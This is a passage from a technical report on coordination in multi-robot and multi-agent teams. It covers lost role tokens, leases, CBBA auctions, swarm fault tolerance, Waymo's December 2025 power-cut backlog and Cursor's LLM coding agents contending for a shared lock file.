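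| Large general team | 500 | 122.7 | 41.3 | 3.4 |

In the drone setting, the share of duplicate plans rose from 31% in teams of 100 to 85% in teams of 500. The teams detected nearly all the duplicates, but the counts do not measure how long detection took or how much work the duplicates wasted before then.

Real robots can create duplicates earlier, when they perceive a task. In *Task assignment with dynamic perception and constrained tasks in a multi-robot system*, Farinelli (2005) worked with AIBO robot dogs and identified limited and noisy perception as the critical source of conflicts. For instance, two robots that see the same ball from different angles may record two balls and create a task for each.

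Machinetta detects a conflict between two plans when somebody belongs to both subteams. Suppose a team has *n* members, and two plans have subteams of *k* and *m* members drawn at random. There are $\binom{n}{m}$ ways to choose the second subteam, and $\binom{n-k}{m}$ of them avoid everyone in the first. The probability that the subteams share at least one member is therefore

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-k}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}}$$

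For two subteams of 20 in a team of 200, this gives about 0.89 (Xu prints 0.88). The subteams share two members on average, even though each contains only a tenth of the team. If the subteams stay at 20, the probability falls to about 0.57 in a team of 500 and about 0.18 in a team of 2,000. At that size, more than four in five conflicting pairs would have no shared member who could notice the conflict.

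Larger subteams would restore the overlap. In a team of 2,000, each subteam would need about 65 members to bring the probability of overlap back to 0.89. Subteam size has to grow roughly with the square root of team size, so there are more members to keep informed about every plan.

Xu calls the formula a lower bound on detection because subteams change as drones hand over roles, and each change is another chance to overlap. This fits the high detection rates in the simulations. But the formula assumes that a shared member always recognises the conflict and that membership is random. Two groups that approach the same target from opposite ends of the radio network may be less likely to share a member than randomly chosen groups. Overlap also doesn't help with a lost token, because no drone holds the token and there is no second plan to cause a conflict.

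### Timeouts and leases

A team can recover a lost task by setting a time limit. The drone that created the token keeps a record of it and issues a replacement if nobody reports the task finished in time. However, a time limit can't distinguish a crashed drone from a slow one, because neither will have reported by the deadline.

Suppose the time a working drone needs for a task is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 minutes. The probability that it is still working after *t* minutes is $e^{-t/10}$, so with a 30-minute timeout it is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. If 400 working drones each hold a task, the team will wrongly reclaim about 20 tasks, and each becomes a duplicate if the first drone carries on.

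| Timeout | Share of live tasks reclaimed | Duplicates in 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 147 |
| 20 minutes | 14% | 54 |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 20 |
| 60 minutes | 0.2% | 1 |

Now suppose four more drones crashed while holding tasks. With a 30-minute timeout, the team reclaims about 24 tasks, only four of which were held by crashed drones. With a 60-minute timeout, it reclaims about five, including the same four. The longer timeout reclaims far fewer tasks by mistake, but it leaves the four abandoned tasks idle for an hour.

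A lease improves on a fixed timeout by letting the holder ask for more time. A drone with a long task can keep it by renewing the lease every few minutes, so the team doesn't mistake slow work for a crash. But the lease can still expire while a drone is working if the drone is out of contact. Sending each renewal several times helps against occasional interference, but a drone behind a ridge may lose every copy. A renewal also shows only that the holder is in contact, so a stuck drone whose software renews automatically can keep a task forever. LLM agents also have problems with forgotten locks that have no expiry date.

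A drone holding a task token should stop work when its lease runs out, even if it can't reach anyone. If all the drones' clocks run at nearly the same speed and the issuer waits slightly longer than the holder before reassigning the task, the first drone will have stopped before the second starts. This only works if the task can be stopped on time, which may not be possible for a munition in its final dive.

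### Replacing a token safely

Designers of computer networks met the lost-token problem before robot researchers did. In a token-ring network, computers pass a single token around a ring, and only the computer holding it may transmit. One computer acts as a monitor and creates a new token if it detects no valid traffic for a set time. This works well because each computer can keep the token only briefly, which limits how long a normal circuit can take. A role token in a drone team, however, has no fixed route, and its holder is allowed to keep it for as long as the task lasts.

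Another classical method avoids timeouts by sending two tokens round the ring. The tokens carry counters that change whenever they meet, and each computer stores the last value it received. If one token returns to a computer with the same value, and the other has not passed since, that other token must be lost, and the computer can create a replacement. The method fails if both tokens disappear. It also requires both to follow the same circuit, which tokens in a network of associates do not do.

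Numbered leases let a team handle results from a drone that returns after its task has been reassigned. Each time the issuer reassigns a task, it gives the new lease a higher number, and whoever receives the results rejects any with a number lower than the highest seen so far. Suppose drone D loses contact while holding lease 7 to photograph a bridge, so a ground station gives lease 8 to drone E. If D later sends its photographs under lease 7, the station can reject them or file them as spares. The team gets one official result, although two drones made the flight.

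Lease numbers help only where something can check them. A ground station can reject an out-of-date report, but nothing at a bridge checks the number when a second drone arrives. The team must also prevent two members from issuing the same number. If a broken radio link splits 400 drones into groups of 250 and 150, both groups could reassign the same task as lease 8. One remedy is to require approval from more than half of the whole team for each new lease, so that only the group of 250 can issue them. Tasks known only to the smaller group then have to wait until the link returns.

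*Decentralized Task Assignment for Multi-item Pickup and Delivery in Logistic Scenarios* (Farinelli, Contini and Zorzi, 2020), a more recent paper on warehouse robots, synchronises the robots' movements by token passing and guarantees that unexpected delays will not cause collisions. Waiting for a late robot is safe in a warehouse, but it would not help if the robot never moved again.

Losing members can also be serious in teams that don't use tokens. *Survive and Thrive* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies teams in which each member plans by simulating many possible sequences of actions. Current methods of this type assume that every member stays available throughout the mission, and the paper shows that they can perform arbitrarily worse than the best possible plan when members drop out. The remaining members' plans can therefore still rely on a lost member, much as an exclusive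 claim can outlast the member that held it.

How quickly a team should replace a missing token depends on how much harm a duplicate would do. If two drones search the same field, the team wastes some fuel, so a short timeout makes sense. If two munitions attack one target, the team loses one it could have used elsewhere, so it may be worth waiting longer or asking a human operator. Replacing an airspace token requires the most caution, because a duplicate could let a fourth drone into a region meant for three.

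## Auctions between drones: conflicting assignments and cascading reallocation

Unlike a token, an auction lets several drones bid for the same task at once, and each drone keeps its own record of which bid is winning. Conflicts are therefore normal during bidding, and the drones rely on messages to resolve them before any drone acts.

Much of this research builds on the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) presented in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. ACBBA, the asynchronous version of CBBA, has the release rule that sent drones B and C to new areas in the flood example.

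### Bidding for a bundle of tasks

CBBA alternates between two phases. In the first, each drone builds a bundle of tasks on its own. It skips any task for which it knows of a higher bid than its own, and adds whichever remaining task would raise its total score the most. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it has no winning bid left to make. The bundle lists tasks in the order the drone added them. A separate list, the path, gives the order it will visit them, and a new task can be inserted anywhere in the path.

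In the second phase, neighbouring drones tell each other the highest bid they know of for each task and which drone made it. They also send the time of their latest information from every teammate, which helps the receiver decide whose information is newer. A drone that finds a higher bid for one of its tasks releases that task and every task it added later, then starts adding tasks again.

Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009) point out in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* that a drone that kept the later tasks would go on basing its decisions on wrong scores.

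Suppose three drones are waiting along a straight river, A at kilometre 10, B at kilometre 24 and C at kilometre 46. Tasks 1 to 4 are at kilometres 16, 34, 60 and 70. A task is worth 100 points, minus one for each kilometre the drone has flown by the time it arrives. Each drone can take two tasks, and all three can reach one another by radio. The table shows each drone's bundle before each exchange of messages, with its bids in brackets.

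| Round | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task 1 (94), task 2 (76) | Task 1 (92), task 2 (74) | Task 2 (88), task 1 (70) |
| 2 | Task 1 (94), task 3 (50) | Task 2 (90), task 3 (64) | Task 2 (88), task 3 (62) |
| 3 | Task 1 (94), task 4 (40) | Task 2 (90), task 3 (64) | Task 3 (86), task 4 (76) |
| Final | Task 1 (94) | Task 2 (90) | Task 3 (86), task 4 (76) |

Here the chain of releases improves the plan. After round 1, B loses task 1 to A and has to release task 2 as well. B can now fly straight to task 2 and reach it after 10 km instead of 26, so its bid rises from 74 to 90 and beats C's 88. C then loses task 2, releases task 3, and bids for task 3 again as its first destination.

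### What CBBA guarantees

The auction is certain to settle only if the scores meet a condition called diminishing marginal gain: a task must never become more valuable to a drone because the drone has added other tasks before it. Let $c_{ij}[b]$ be the amount that task $j$ adds to drone $i$'s score when the drone already has bundle $b$, and let $b \oplus b'$ be the same bundle with more tasks at the end. The condition is

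$$c_{ij}[b] \ge c_{ij}[b \oplus b']$$

The river scores meet it, because visiting another task first can't get a drone to its destination any sooner.

Under this condition, the highest bid that any drone could make for any task cannot be beaten. Once every drone has received that bid, the task is settled, and the same argument applies to the highest remaining bid. If a message needs at most $D$ exchanges to cross the network, a team therefore settles $N$ tasks within $N \times D$ rounds, provided that the network stays fixed and the drones exchange messages in step. This limit was four rounds for the river auction, which took three.

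Choi and colleagues prove that CBBA produces conflict-free assignments with a guaranteed minimum quality. Bertuccelli and colleagues give that minimum as half the best possible score and report that CBBA reached about 93% in tests.

Without the condition, an auction can cycle forever. Suppose drone A values task 1 at 10 and task 2 at 5, but both together at 25, perhaps because they are next to each other. Drone B values task 1 at 5, task 2 at 10, and both together at 25. A bids 10 for task 1 and then 15 for task 2, while B bids 10 for task 2 and then 15 for task 1. Each drone is outbid on the task it added first, so it must also release the second task, which it has just won. If they keep following the rules, they return to the same position two exchanges later.

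Scores based on extra flying can break the condition in this way, since a task beside one already on the route needs little extra flying. Lott and Honary used such scores in their benchmark, where ACBBA failed to settle in 2 of 100 trials with ten targets even though every message was delivered. The scoring may be the reason, although they did not test that.

One solution is to "warp" the bids. In a common version, a drone may not bid more for a task than its lowest bid for any task earlier in the bundle. In the example above, both bids of 15 would fall to 10, and a tie-break in A's favour would give A both tasks. However, warped bids no longer show what a task is worth to a drone. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses warped bids to share out observations between satellites, because the value of one observation depends on the others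 in the bundle. It also replaces CBBA's original stopping rule, under which each member waits until no new messages have arrived for a set number of rounds, because that wait would have left too little time to schedule the observations.

### How one new task moves three others

Now suppose task 5 appears on the river at kilometre 6, which is 4 km from A. In full replanning, the drones clear their bundles and hold the whole auction again. A's highest bid is now for task 5. If A goes there first, it reaches task 1 after 14 km, so its bid for task 1 falls from 94 to 86 and B wins that task with 92. B would then reach task 2 only after 26 km, so C wins it. C takes task 3 as its second task and has no room for task 4, which goes to B at the other end of the river.

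The table compares this with an auction for task 5 alone, in which the drones keep their existing bundles.

| Task | Before task 5 | Full replanning | Auction for task 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 94 points | B, 92 points | A, 86 points |
| 2 | B, 90 points | C, 88 points | B, 90 points |
| 3 | C, 86 points | C, 62 points | C, 86 points |
| 4 | C, 76 points | B, 38 points | C, 76 points |
| 5 | – | A, 96 points | A, 96 points |
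| Total | 346 | 376 | 434 |

Under full replanning, adding task 5 causes three reassignments, and drone C reaches task 3 after flying 38 km instead of 14. When the drones bid only for task 5, each keeps its existing tasks. Drone A adds task 5 to the end of its bundle but visits it first.

The chain is this long because B starts closer to A's task 1 (8 km) than to its own task 2 (10 km), and C starts closer to B's task 2 (12 km) than to its own task 3 (14 km). Full replanning still achieves more than 85% of the highest possible total, well above the guaranteed half, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many tasks are reassigned.

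### When the drones' information differs

Before CBBA, a common approach was for every drone to calculate the whole assignment itself, which can cause conflicts if the drones' information differs even slightly. Suppose drone A calculates that sending A to target 1 and B to target 2 takes 20 km of flying in total, and that the reverse takes 21 km. Drone B has a slightly different position for target 2, so it calculates 22 km for the first assignment and 21 km for the reverse. Each drone follows the assignment it calculated to be shorter, so both fly to target 1 and neither visits target 2.

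*Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs* (Alighanbari, 2007) addresses this problem with a method called robust decentralised task assignment (RDTA). Each drone uses its own information to draw up a shortlist of plans for itself. The drones then exchange shortlists, and each runs the same selection on the pooled plans, so they can choose the same combination even if they disagree about where the targets are. However, the exchange takes time, and a drone that misses a shortlist may make a different selection.

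CBBA requires drones to agree only on the bids. If B has a target's position wrong, it may win a task that another drone could do better, but the task still has one winner once the bidding settles. The rules also handle the opposite conflict, in which each drone leaves a task to the other. If A's records name C as the winner and C's records name A, a message from either one makes the receiver clear its record, which reopens the task. In the flood example, area 2 would have been reopened to bids as soon as a message got through from A to C.

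A drone that cannot receive messages is harder to deal with. Suppose C's receiver fails after the first exchange in the original river auction, but its transmitter still works. C never learns that B has bid 90 for task 2, so it keeps tasks 2 and 3. B keeps them too, because it has outbid C for both. Task 4 goes to A, which reaches it after 60 km, whereas C would have reached it after 24 km. If C had missed only B's messages, A could have passed on B's bids, because drones in CBBA send the highest bids they know of, not just their own.

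*CC-OPI* (2026) notes that CBBA is proven to settle even when links between drones come and go, as long as the links that appear over time connect the whole team. When communication falls below that level, assignment quality drops substantially.

Lott and Honary measured how often message loss prevented agreement. Four stationary simulated robots tried to divide ten targets among themselves. An assignment counted as stable only if it was complete and free of conflicts, and then stayed the same for more than ten rounds. With half the messages lost, ACBBA produced a stable assignment in only 9 of 100 trials, down from 98 without loss. In another 26 trials it reached a complete assignment but did not keep it.

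HIPC, a method in which each robot also predicts which tasks its teammates will take, was stable in all 100 trials at the same level of message loss. Its robots can reconstruct part of the plan when a message is missing. ACBBA robots send only the records that have changed, so a teammate that misses a change may never receive it.

Disagreement also wastes travel. Across the benchmark's conditions with unreliable communication, teams using PI made an average of 3.4 visits per mission to targets that a teammate had already visited, compared with 1.3 for teams using HIPC. Both algorithms were set up to keep the team's total travel low.

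### Churn: replanning on noise

A drone can also keep changing course even if no messages are lost. If its sensors are noisy, the targets' estimated scores change with each measurement, and a planner that responds to every change redirects the drone in response to noise.

Suppose a drone chooses between two equally distant targets worth 50 and 48 points, and each measurement of a score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the drone replans every second, it will pick the wrong target about 39% of the time and change its choice about 28 times a minute.

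Bertuccelli and colleagues simulated this kind of churn with two drones and three targets. In one run, a drone kept switching among all three targets before settling on target 2, although target 1 was the best choice. In another, the planner first assigned drone 1 all three targets, then only target 3, and by the fourth step targets 1 and 2.

Their remedy adds a bonus, $\Delta_{ij}$, to drone $i$'s score for task $j$ if the drone already has that task:

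$$\tilde{c}_{ij} = c_{ij} + \Delta_{ij}$$

With the bonus, the drone in the first run settled on target 1. In the second run, the assignments stopped changing by the fourth step, and the division of targets was optimal. Bertuccelli and colleagues add that the bonus does not affect whether the auction settles, because the scores still have diminishing marginal gain.

A bonus of 15 points would reduce switching in the two-target example from about 28 times a minute to less than once. But it would also delay useful switches. If the other target really became worth 10 points more, the drone would need about four more measurements on average before it switched. With perfect sensors it would never switch, because the real difference is smaller than the bonus.

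The bonus can stop a cascade too. In the river example, a bonus of 10 points would leave tasks 1 to 4 with their original drones even under full replanning, and A would take task 5.

A fixed bonus is hard to choose because the right size depends on the noise. Alighanbari had already developed a method that adjusts the switching penalty during the mission according to how much the plan has been changing. It acts as a filter that can be tuned to ignore rapid fluctuations and respond to slower ones. He then combined it with a planner that allows for errors in the scores when first choosing a plan, and found that the combination performed better than either alone.

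The tests with two drones are too small to show how much churn a bonus would remove in a large team. Bertuccelli and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation, in which three Predator drones followed cars over a model of Baghdad. The cars' movements came from GPS recordings of 40 vehicles in Lubbock, Texas. The planner updated the routes every 10 seconds, and the drones' immediate plans did not churn much, partly because the scores gave less weight to cars that a drone would reach later. The simulation did not include lost messages, uncertain target positions or the time an aircraft needs to turn.

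Alighanbari's earlier thesis, *Task assignment algorithms for teams of UAVs in dynamic environments* (2004), reports tests of assignment algorithms on two hardware platforms as well as in simulation.

### Remedies and their costs

The auction for task 5 alone is an extreme form of partial replanning, in which the team reopens only part of the existing plan. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (Lott and Honary, 2026) describes a version by Buckman and colleagues that reopens selected parts of a CBBA assignment and can limit which robots take part. This reduces the work and the number of reassignments, but it can preserve commitments that no longer make sense. For example, if A had already held two tasks when task 5 appeared, neither A nor C would have had room for it. B would have won with a bid of 62 and flown 38 km to a task only 4 km from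 A.

Designers can also collect several new tasks before reopening the auction. Lott and Honary tested this with four simulated robots and 50 targets, 42 of which appeared during the mission. They compared announcing each target immediately with announcing targets in batches of two, four or eight. Batching reduced both the number of planning calculations and the total computing time in 31 of 48 comparisons, but increased both in 11.

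When targets appeared slowly, waiting for four of them delayed the average visit to a new target by 20 to 24 seconds. Limiting the wait to 10 seconds worked better in some cases. For HIPC robots with targets arriving quickly, it cut computing time by 19% and delayed the average visit by only 1.4 seconds. The trade-off between computing time and delay also depends on the hardware. In four test missions on a slow microcontroller, waiting for four targets cut HIPC's computing time by 60%, and the robots reached targets 39% sooner because they spent less time calculating.

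Shorter bundles limit how many later tasks a robot has to release. In the companion study of bundle length, Lott and Honary found that ACBBA teams travelled least with bundles of up to twelve tasks when every message arrived, but with bundles of two when a quarter of messages were lost. Keeping the longer bundles under message loss increased total travel by 14% and the longest individual route by 30%. When communication was good, however, limiting robots to one task at a time increased total travel from 66 grid steps to 81.

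In the original CBBA, the drones work in rounds, so one slow drone can hold up the rest. Asynchronous versions such as ACBBA avoid this by having each robot act on messages as they arrive, but its teammates' records may change while it is still calculating. In Lott and Honary's experiment with new targets, 59 of 750 ACBBA missions stopped making progress when the simulation counted the robots' computing time, whereas all 750 finished when it treated computing as instantaneous. No messages were lost in either case, so delay alone was enough to cause the failures.

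Communication becomes a bigger problem as teams grow. Suppose 200 drones, each with four radio neighbours, share 400 tasks. If every drone sends its full records to each neighbour, each message contains 400 bids, 400 winners and 200 timestamps, and one round of the auction requires 800 messages. If a message needs ten exchanges to cross the network, the auction could in theory take up to 4,000 rounds, though it would normally take fewer because many tasks settle at the same time. A task token, by contrast, goes to one neighbour at a time.

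*Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) reduces the traffic by having drones send messages only when something relevant has changed. This method produced similar assignments with up to 52% less communication. The paper did not test packet loss, which is an important gap because each lost message matters more when drones send fewer.

*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) tested related methods with 10% and 30% of messages lost and with robot failures. It also describes a version of CBBA that divides a swarm into geographical clusters, each with a smaller assignment problem. Clusters reduce message traffic and can keep a cascade within one cluster, but a drone may be unable to bid for the nearest task if it is across a boundary.

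There is little evidence on how auctions perform in teams of hundreds when messages are lost. The largest team in Lott and Honary's benchmark had 24 robots, and its tests of whether an assignment would settle used only four. Even with four robots and every message delivered, ACBBA took a median of 310 seconds of computing time to divide up 50 targets before the robots moved, compared with less than a tenth of a second for ten targets.

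## Physical robots and vehicle fleets: partial failures and shared bottlenecks

Apart from Machinetta's test flights, most of the failures described so far happened in simulators. Real machines also break in ways that leave them partly working. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested how such a machine affects a robot swarm, a group of simple robots that all follow the same local rules, with no shared plan or assigned tasks.

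### A robot that stops moving but keeps signalling

Ten e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, had to travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot followed three rules:

- If it gets too close to another robot, it turns away.
- If it has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds, it turns towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimates from its neighbours' flashing infrared lights.
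- If the beacon's light reaches it, it keeps slightly more distance from its neighbours than it would in their shadow.

No single robot can locate the beacon, because its sensor registers only whether the light reaches it. The wider spacing on the lit side shifts the whole swarm towards the beacon at about 12 cm a minute. The swarm needs at least five robots to move this way.

Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled one or two robots at a time, either completely or only in the motors, and ran each case ten times. They measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of the failed robots. The baseline is the time the swarm would have taken if the failure had not slowed it.

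| Failure | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 s (six runs) | – |

A robot that fails completely has its lights off, so the others steer round it like any other obstacle. If only its motors fail, its lights keep flashing, and its neighbours still include it when they estimate the centre of the swarm. They therefore keep turning back towards it, anchoring the swarm. The swarm escapes only when its drift towards the beacon overcomes that attraction.

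With two such anchors, the swarm failed to reach the beacon in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones. One dead robot added 59 seconds to the baseline time, which is too little to distinguish from chance in ten runs that varied this much.

The trials showed that spare robots cannot help a swarm much if they are circling a broken neighbour. This confirmed a doubt that Winfield and Nembrini had already raised in *Safety in Numbers* about the common claim that swarms are robust because they have plenty of spares.

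### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield used these measurements to estimate how reliability changes with swarm size. They assumed that each robot fails at random, on average once every eight hours, a figure that comes from a two-year record of 13 robots from three manufacturers. If $\lambda$ is the failure rate, the probability that at least $k$ of $N$ robots still work after time $t$ is

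$$P(k,N,t)=\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^{i}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)^{N-i}$$

If any five working robots were enough, extra robots could only help. However, the swarm also has to get away from the robots that fail, and a larger swarm does this more slowly. Its width grows with $\sqrt{N}$ and its speed falls with $1/\sqrt{N}$. On average it has to travel half its own width to leave a failed robot behind, so the time this takes is proportional to $N$:

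$$t_s = S \cdot N$$

The ten-robot trials with one motor failure took 879 seconds, which gives $S = 87.9$ seconds per robot. The trials also suggested that a swarm can cope with up to a tenth of its robots failed, so Bjerknes and Winfield set $k$ to $0.9N$. Reliability is then the probability that no more than a tenth fail during the time the swarm needs to get clear.

The table applies these formulas to four swarm sizes. Bjerknes and Winfield modelled only motor failures. The last column repeats the calculation using the 387 seconds they measured for one dead robot.

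| Robots | Time to get clear, failed motors | Reliability, failed motors | Reliability, dead robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 29 min | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 59 min | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 80 | 117 min | below 0.01 | 0.57 |

Both kinds of failure eventually overwhelm a growing swarm, but motor failures do so at a much smaller size. With more dependable robots that each fail only once in 24 hours, a swarm can have about 70 members, instead of 20, before its reliability falls below 0.9.

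The exact sizes are not very reliable, because the model extrapolates from ten robots and assumes every failure is the worst kind. It also applies only to work that depends on robots acting together. If each robot could reach the beacon alone, a broken one would reduce the swarm's work by little more than its own share.

### When more robots collect less

Robots that are working properly can also slow one another down. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus measured this in *A Study of Scalability Properties in Robotic Teams*. They used simulation because they wanted thousands of trials, which would have been hard to set up by hand with physical robots. The robots had nine minutes to find 40 pucks in a field of about 5 by 5 metres and carry them to a base in the middle. The researchers tested teams of 1 to 30 robots with eight ways of handling close encounters, and ran each combination 100 times.

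In an idealised version where robots could pass straight through one another, each extra robot increased the number of pucks collected, but by less and less. In every realistic version, the number peaked and then fell as the team grew.

The team size that collected the most pucks depended on the coordination method. Robots with no method got stuck when another robot blocked the way. Their best team had three members and collected about 21 pucks, while a team of ten collected fewer than nine. With a method named Aggression, each robot in a close encounter chose at random between pushing forward and backing away. Teams using this method did best with ten members, collecting about 31 pucks, not far below the 36 that ten idealised robots collected.

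In very large teams, the robots with no method levelled off at about four pucks. A single robot working alone collected ten or eleven.

Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the decline to interference, which they define as the time a robot spends dealing with actual or expected collisions, including detours beforehand and recovery afterwards. Across the teams, interference and productivity had a correlation of −0.94. Part of this correlation follows from the definition, since a robot avoiding a teammate is usually not collecting pucks.

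Rosenfeld and colleagues ran a better test of the cause by removing the bottleneck. They counted a puck as delivered as soon as a robot picked it up, so the robots no longer had to converge on the base. Every team they tested then kept improving as robots were added. This change also eliminated the trip back to the base, so it did not isolate the effect of crowding. But a second experiment, in which robots searched for the way out of a small room, showed the same pattern: larger teams did worse when the exit was wide enough for only one robot, but not after the researchers enlarged the room and widened the exit.

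The best method depended on team size. In a method named Noise, robots steered slightly away from one another and added a small random turn. This took little time and worked best in teams of up to seven robots, but interference rose steeply in larger teams. The Aggression method took more time from the start, but its interference grew only in proportion to team size.

Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore combined Noise and Aggression. A robot tried Noise when a teammate came within two robot radii, and switched to Aggression only if the distance shrank to one radius. The team using this combination collected significantly more pucks than a team using either method alone. The robots exchanged no messages, so the improvement came entirely from how each one reacted to what was nearby.

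Hamann, Aust and Reina, in *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms*, report that curves of performance against swarm size have similar features across many applications. The peak is therefore unlikely to be specific to collecting pucks, although its position has to be measured separately for each task.

### The Waymo fleet in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a fleet of driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote operator that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply.

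Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline of what followed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal, the operators took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

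The company had given the same explanation within days of the power cut. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) described a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog and added to congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative largely repeated this account to the regulator in January. Both accounts indicate that many cars requested confirmation at once and overloaded the queue. But the press reports rely on Waymo's own word, and neither of its accounts gives the number of requests or how long the cars waited for an answer.

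Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, and more than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the queue. It also counts stops, not cars, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis.

These cars shared a limited supply of operators, and the failure was contention for those operators. The cars were not dividing tasks as a team, and no car had promised to do anything that another relied on, so there were no commitments to conflict and no token to lose. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

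A queue like this can stop most of a fleet. Suppose 100 cars share ten operators, who each need one minute per request. If each car asks for help once every 20 minutes of driving, the operators receive about five requests a minute and answer almost immediately. Then a power cut makes each car ask once every four minutes of driving. The operators can answer only ten requests a minute, which is as many as 40 moving cars produce. The fleet settles with 40 cars moving, ten getting an answer and 50 waiting about five minutes each. Adding 50 more cars would lengthen the queue by 50 and leave the number moving at 40.

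Staffing that is ample on a normal day was inadequate here because the requests were not independent. One power cut caused hundreds of cars to request confirmation at the same time, much as identical LLM agents in Anthropic's tests flooded a shared queue. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

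*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers trying to get cars moved faced another queue on Waymo's telephone line for first responders, where one spent 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency warns that the city did not design its records to measure the effect of driverless cars, which is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

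Waymo's main remedy reduces the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there can cross more dark junctions without asking. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can act before a long queue forms. In the example above, halving how often cars ask would help as much as doubling the number of operators.

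### Half-working machines and occupied space

Partial failures make it harder for a team to know when to replace a member. When an e-puck's motors fail, its lights flash exactly as before, so its neighbours get no sign as clear as the loss of a helicopter in Tambe's simulations. Bjerknes and Winfield expect the motor drive to be the least reliable part of such a robot.

In principle, a robot could compare its neighbours' movement with its own and ignore any that have stopped. Shefi et al. point out that the robot would need a good estimate of its own speed and heading, which robots often get wrong. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested another option, a form of predictive maintenance for swarms that deals with gradual faults before they hinder the other robots. In almost all the cases tested, it performed as well as or better than waiting for a fault. A motor that fails without warning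 would still leave a stopped robot holding back the others.

Robots and vehicles can get in each other's way physically, a problem that purely digital teams avoid. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention earlier package-delivery simulations in which agents did not compete for space. Adding agents eventually stopped helping, but it never made the team perform worse. A stopped car, by contrast, occupies a lane, so a delay in helping it can hold up other cars that need no help.

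The order in which operators answer requests can also matter. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law and policy, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so operators might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote service treats every car as independent. An operator who takes requests in order of arrival could clear a car to proceed while the one in front is still waiting for an answer.

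## Cursor's hundreds of coding agents: locks held too long or never released

Coding agents can queue for a shared file much as the Waymo cars queued for operators. Cursor, the code-editor company, had this problem in the winter of 2025–26, when it tried to build a web browser with a team of LLM agents. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, described the early failures in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 and gave more detail a few weeks later in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

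### Twenty agents and one lock

All the agents in the first team had the same role. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, then claimed a task and updated its own status. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task at once.

Agents held the lock for too long or never released it. Some failed while holding it. Others tried to acquire a lock they already had, or changed the file without acquiring the lock. More prompting did not help, and Lin concluded that the agents didn't understand the significance of holding the lock.

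Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three (one to three in the second post) and spent most of their time waiting. Long lock holds could explain the slowdown. If an agent working alone takes ten minutes per task and holds the lock for 30 seconds of that, a team can complete a task every 30 seconds, which is enough to keep 20 agents busy. If each agent holds the lock for four minutes instead, the team completes one task every four minutes, the output of 2.5 agents working without waiting. A throughput of two or three agents would mean that each agent held the lock for a third to a half of the time it spent working on a task.

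Changing one line of a file should take far less time than that, so the agents probably held the lock while they worked or decided what to do. Forgotten locks would also have reduced throughput, and Lin does not separate the two causes.

A forgotten lock did more damage among Cursor's agents than a lost role token does in a drone team, because every agent needed the same file to claim any task, while a token covers only one task. Carlini's compiler team had a separate lock file for each task, so a forgotten lock there would have blocked only that task.

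A lease would have freed the file eventually, but Lin doesn't mention one in either post. A lease also would not have stopped an agent from writing without the lock, because the software has to refuse such writes. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that managing locks demands far more of a model than working in a system that enforces the rules itself.

### Optimistic concurrency control

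Cursor's second attempt removed the lock. Under optimistic concurrency control, a method that comes from databases, agents read freely, and a write fails if the state has changed since the agent last read it. A common way to check is to number each version of the file:

1. Agents A and B both read version 41 of the task file, which lists task 7 as free.
2. A claims task 7 and submits its change with the number 41. The file is still at version 41, so the system accepts the change and saves the file as version 42.
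3. B also tries to claim task 7 and submits the number 41. The system rejects the change because the file is now at version 42.
4. B reads version 42, finds that A has task 7, and claims task 8.

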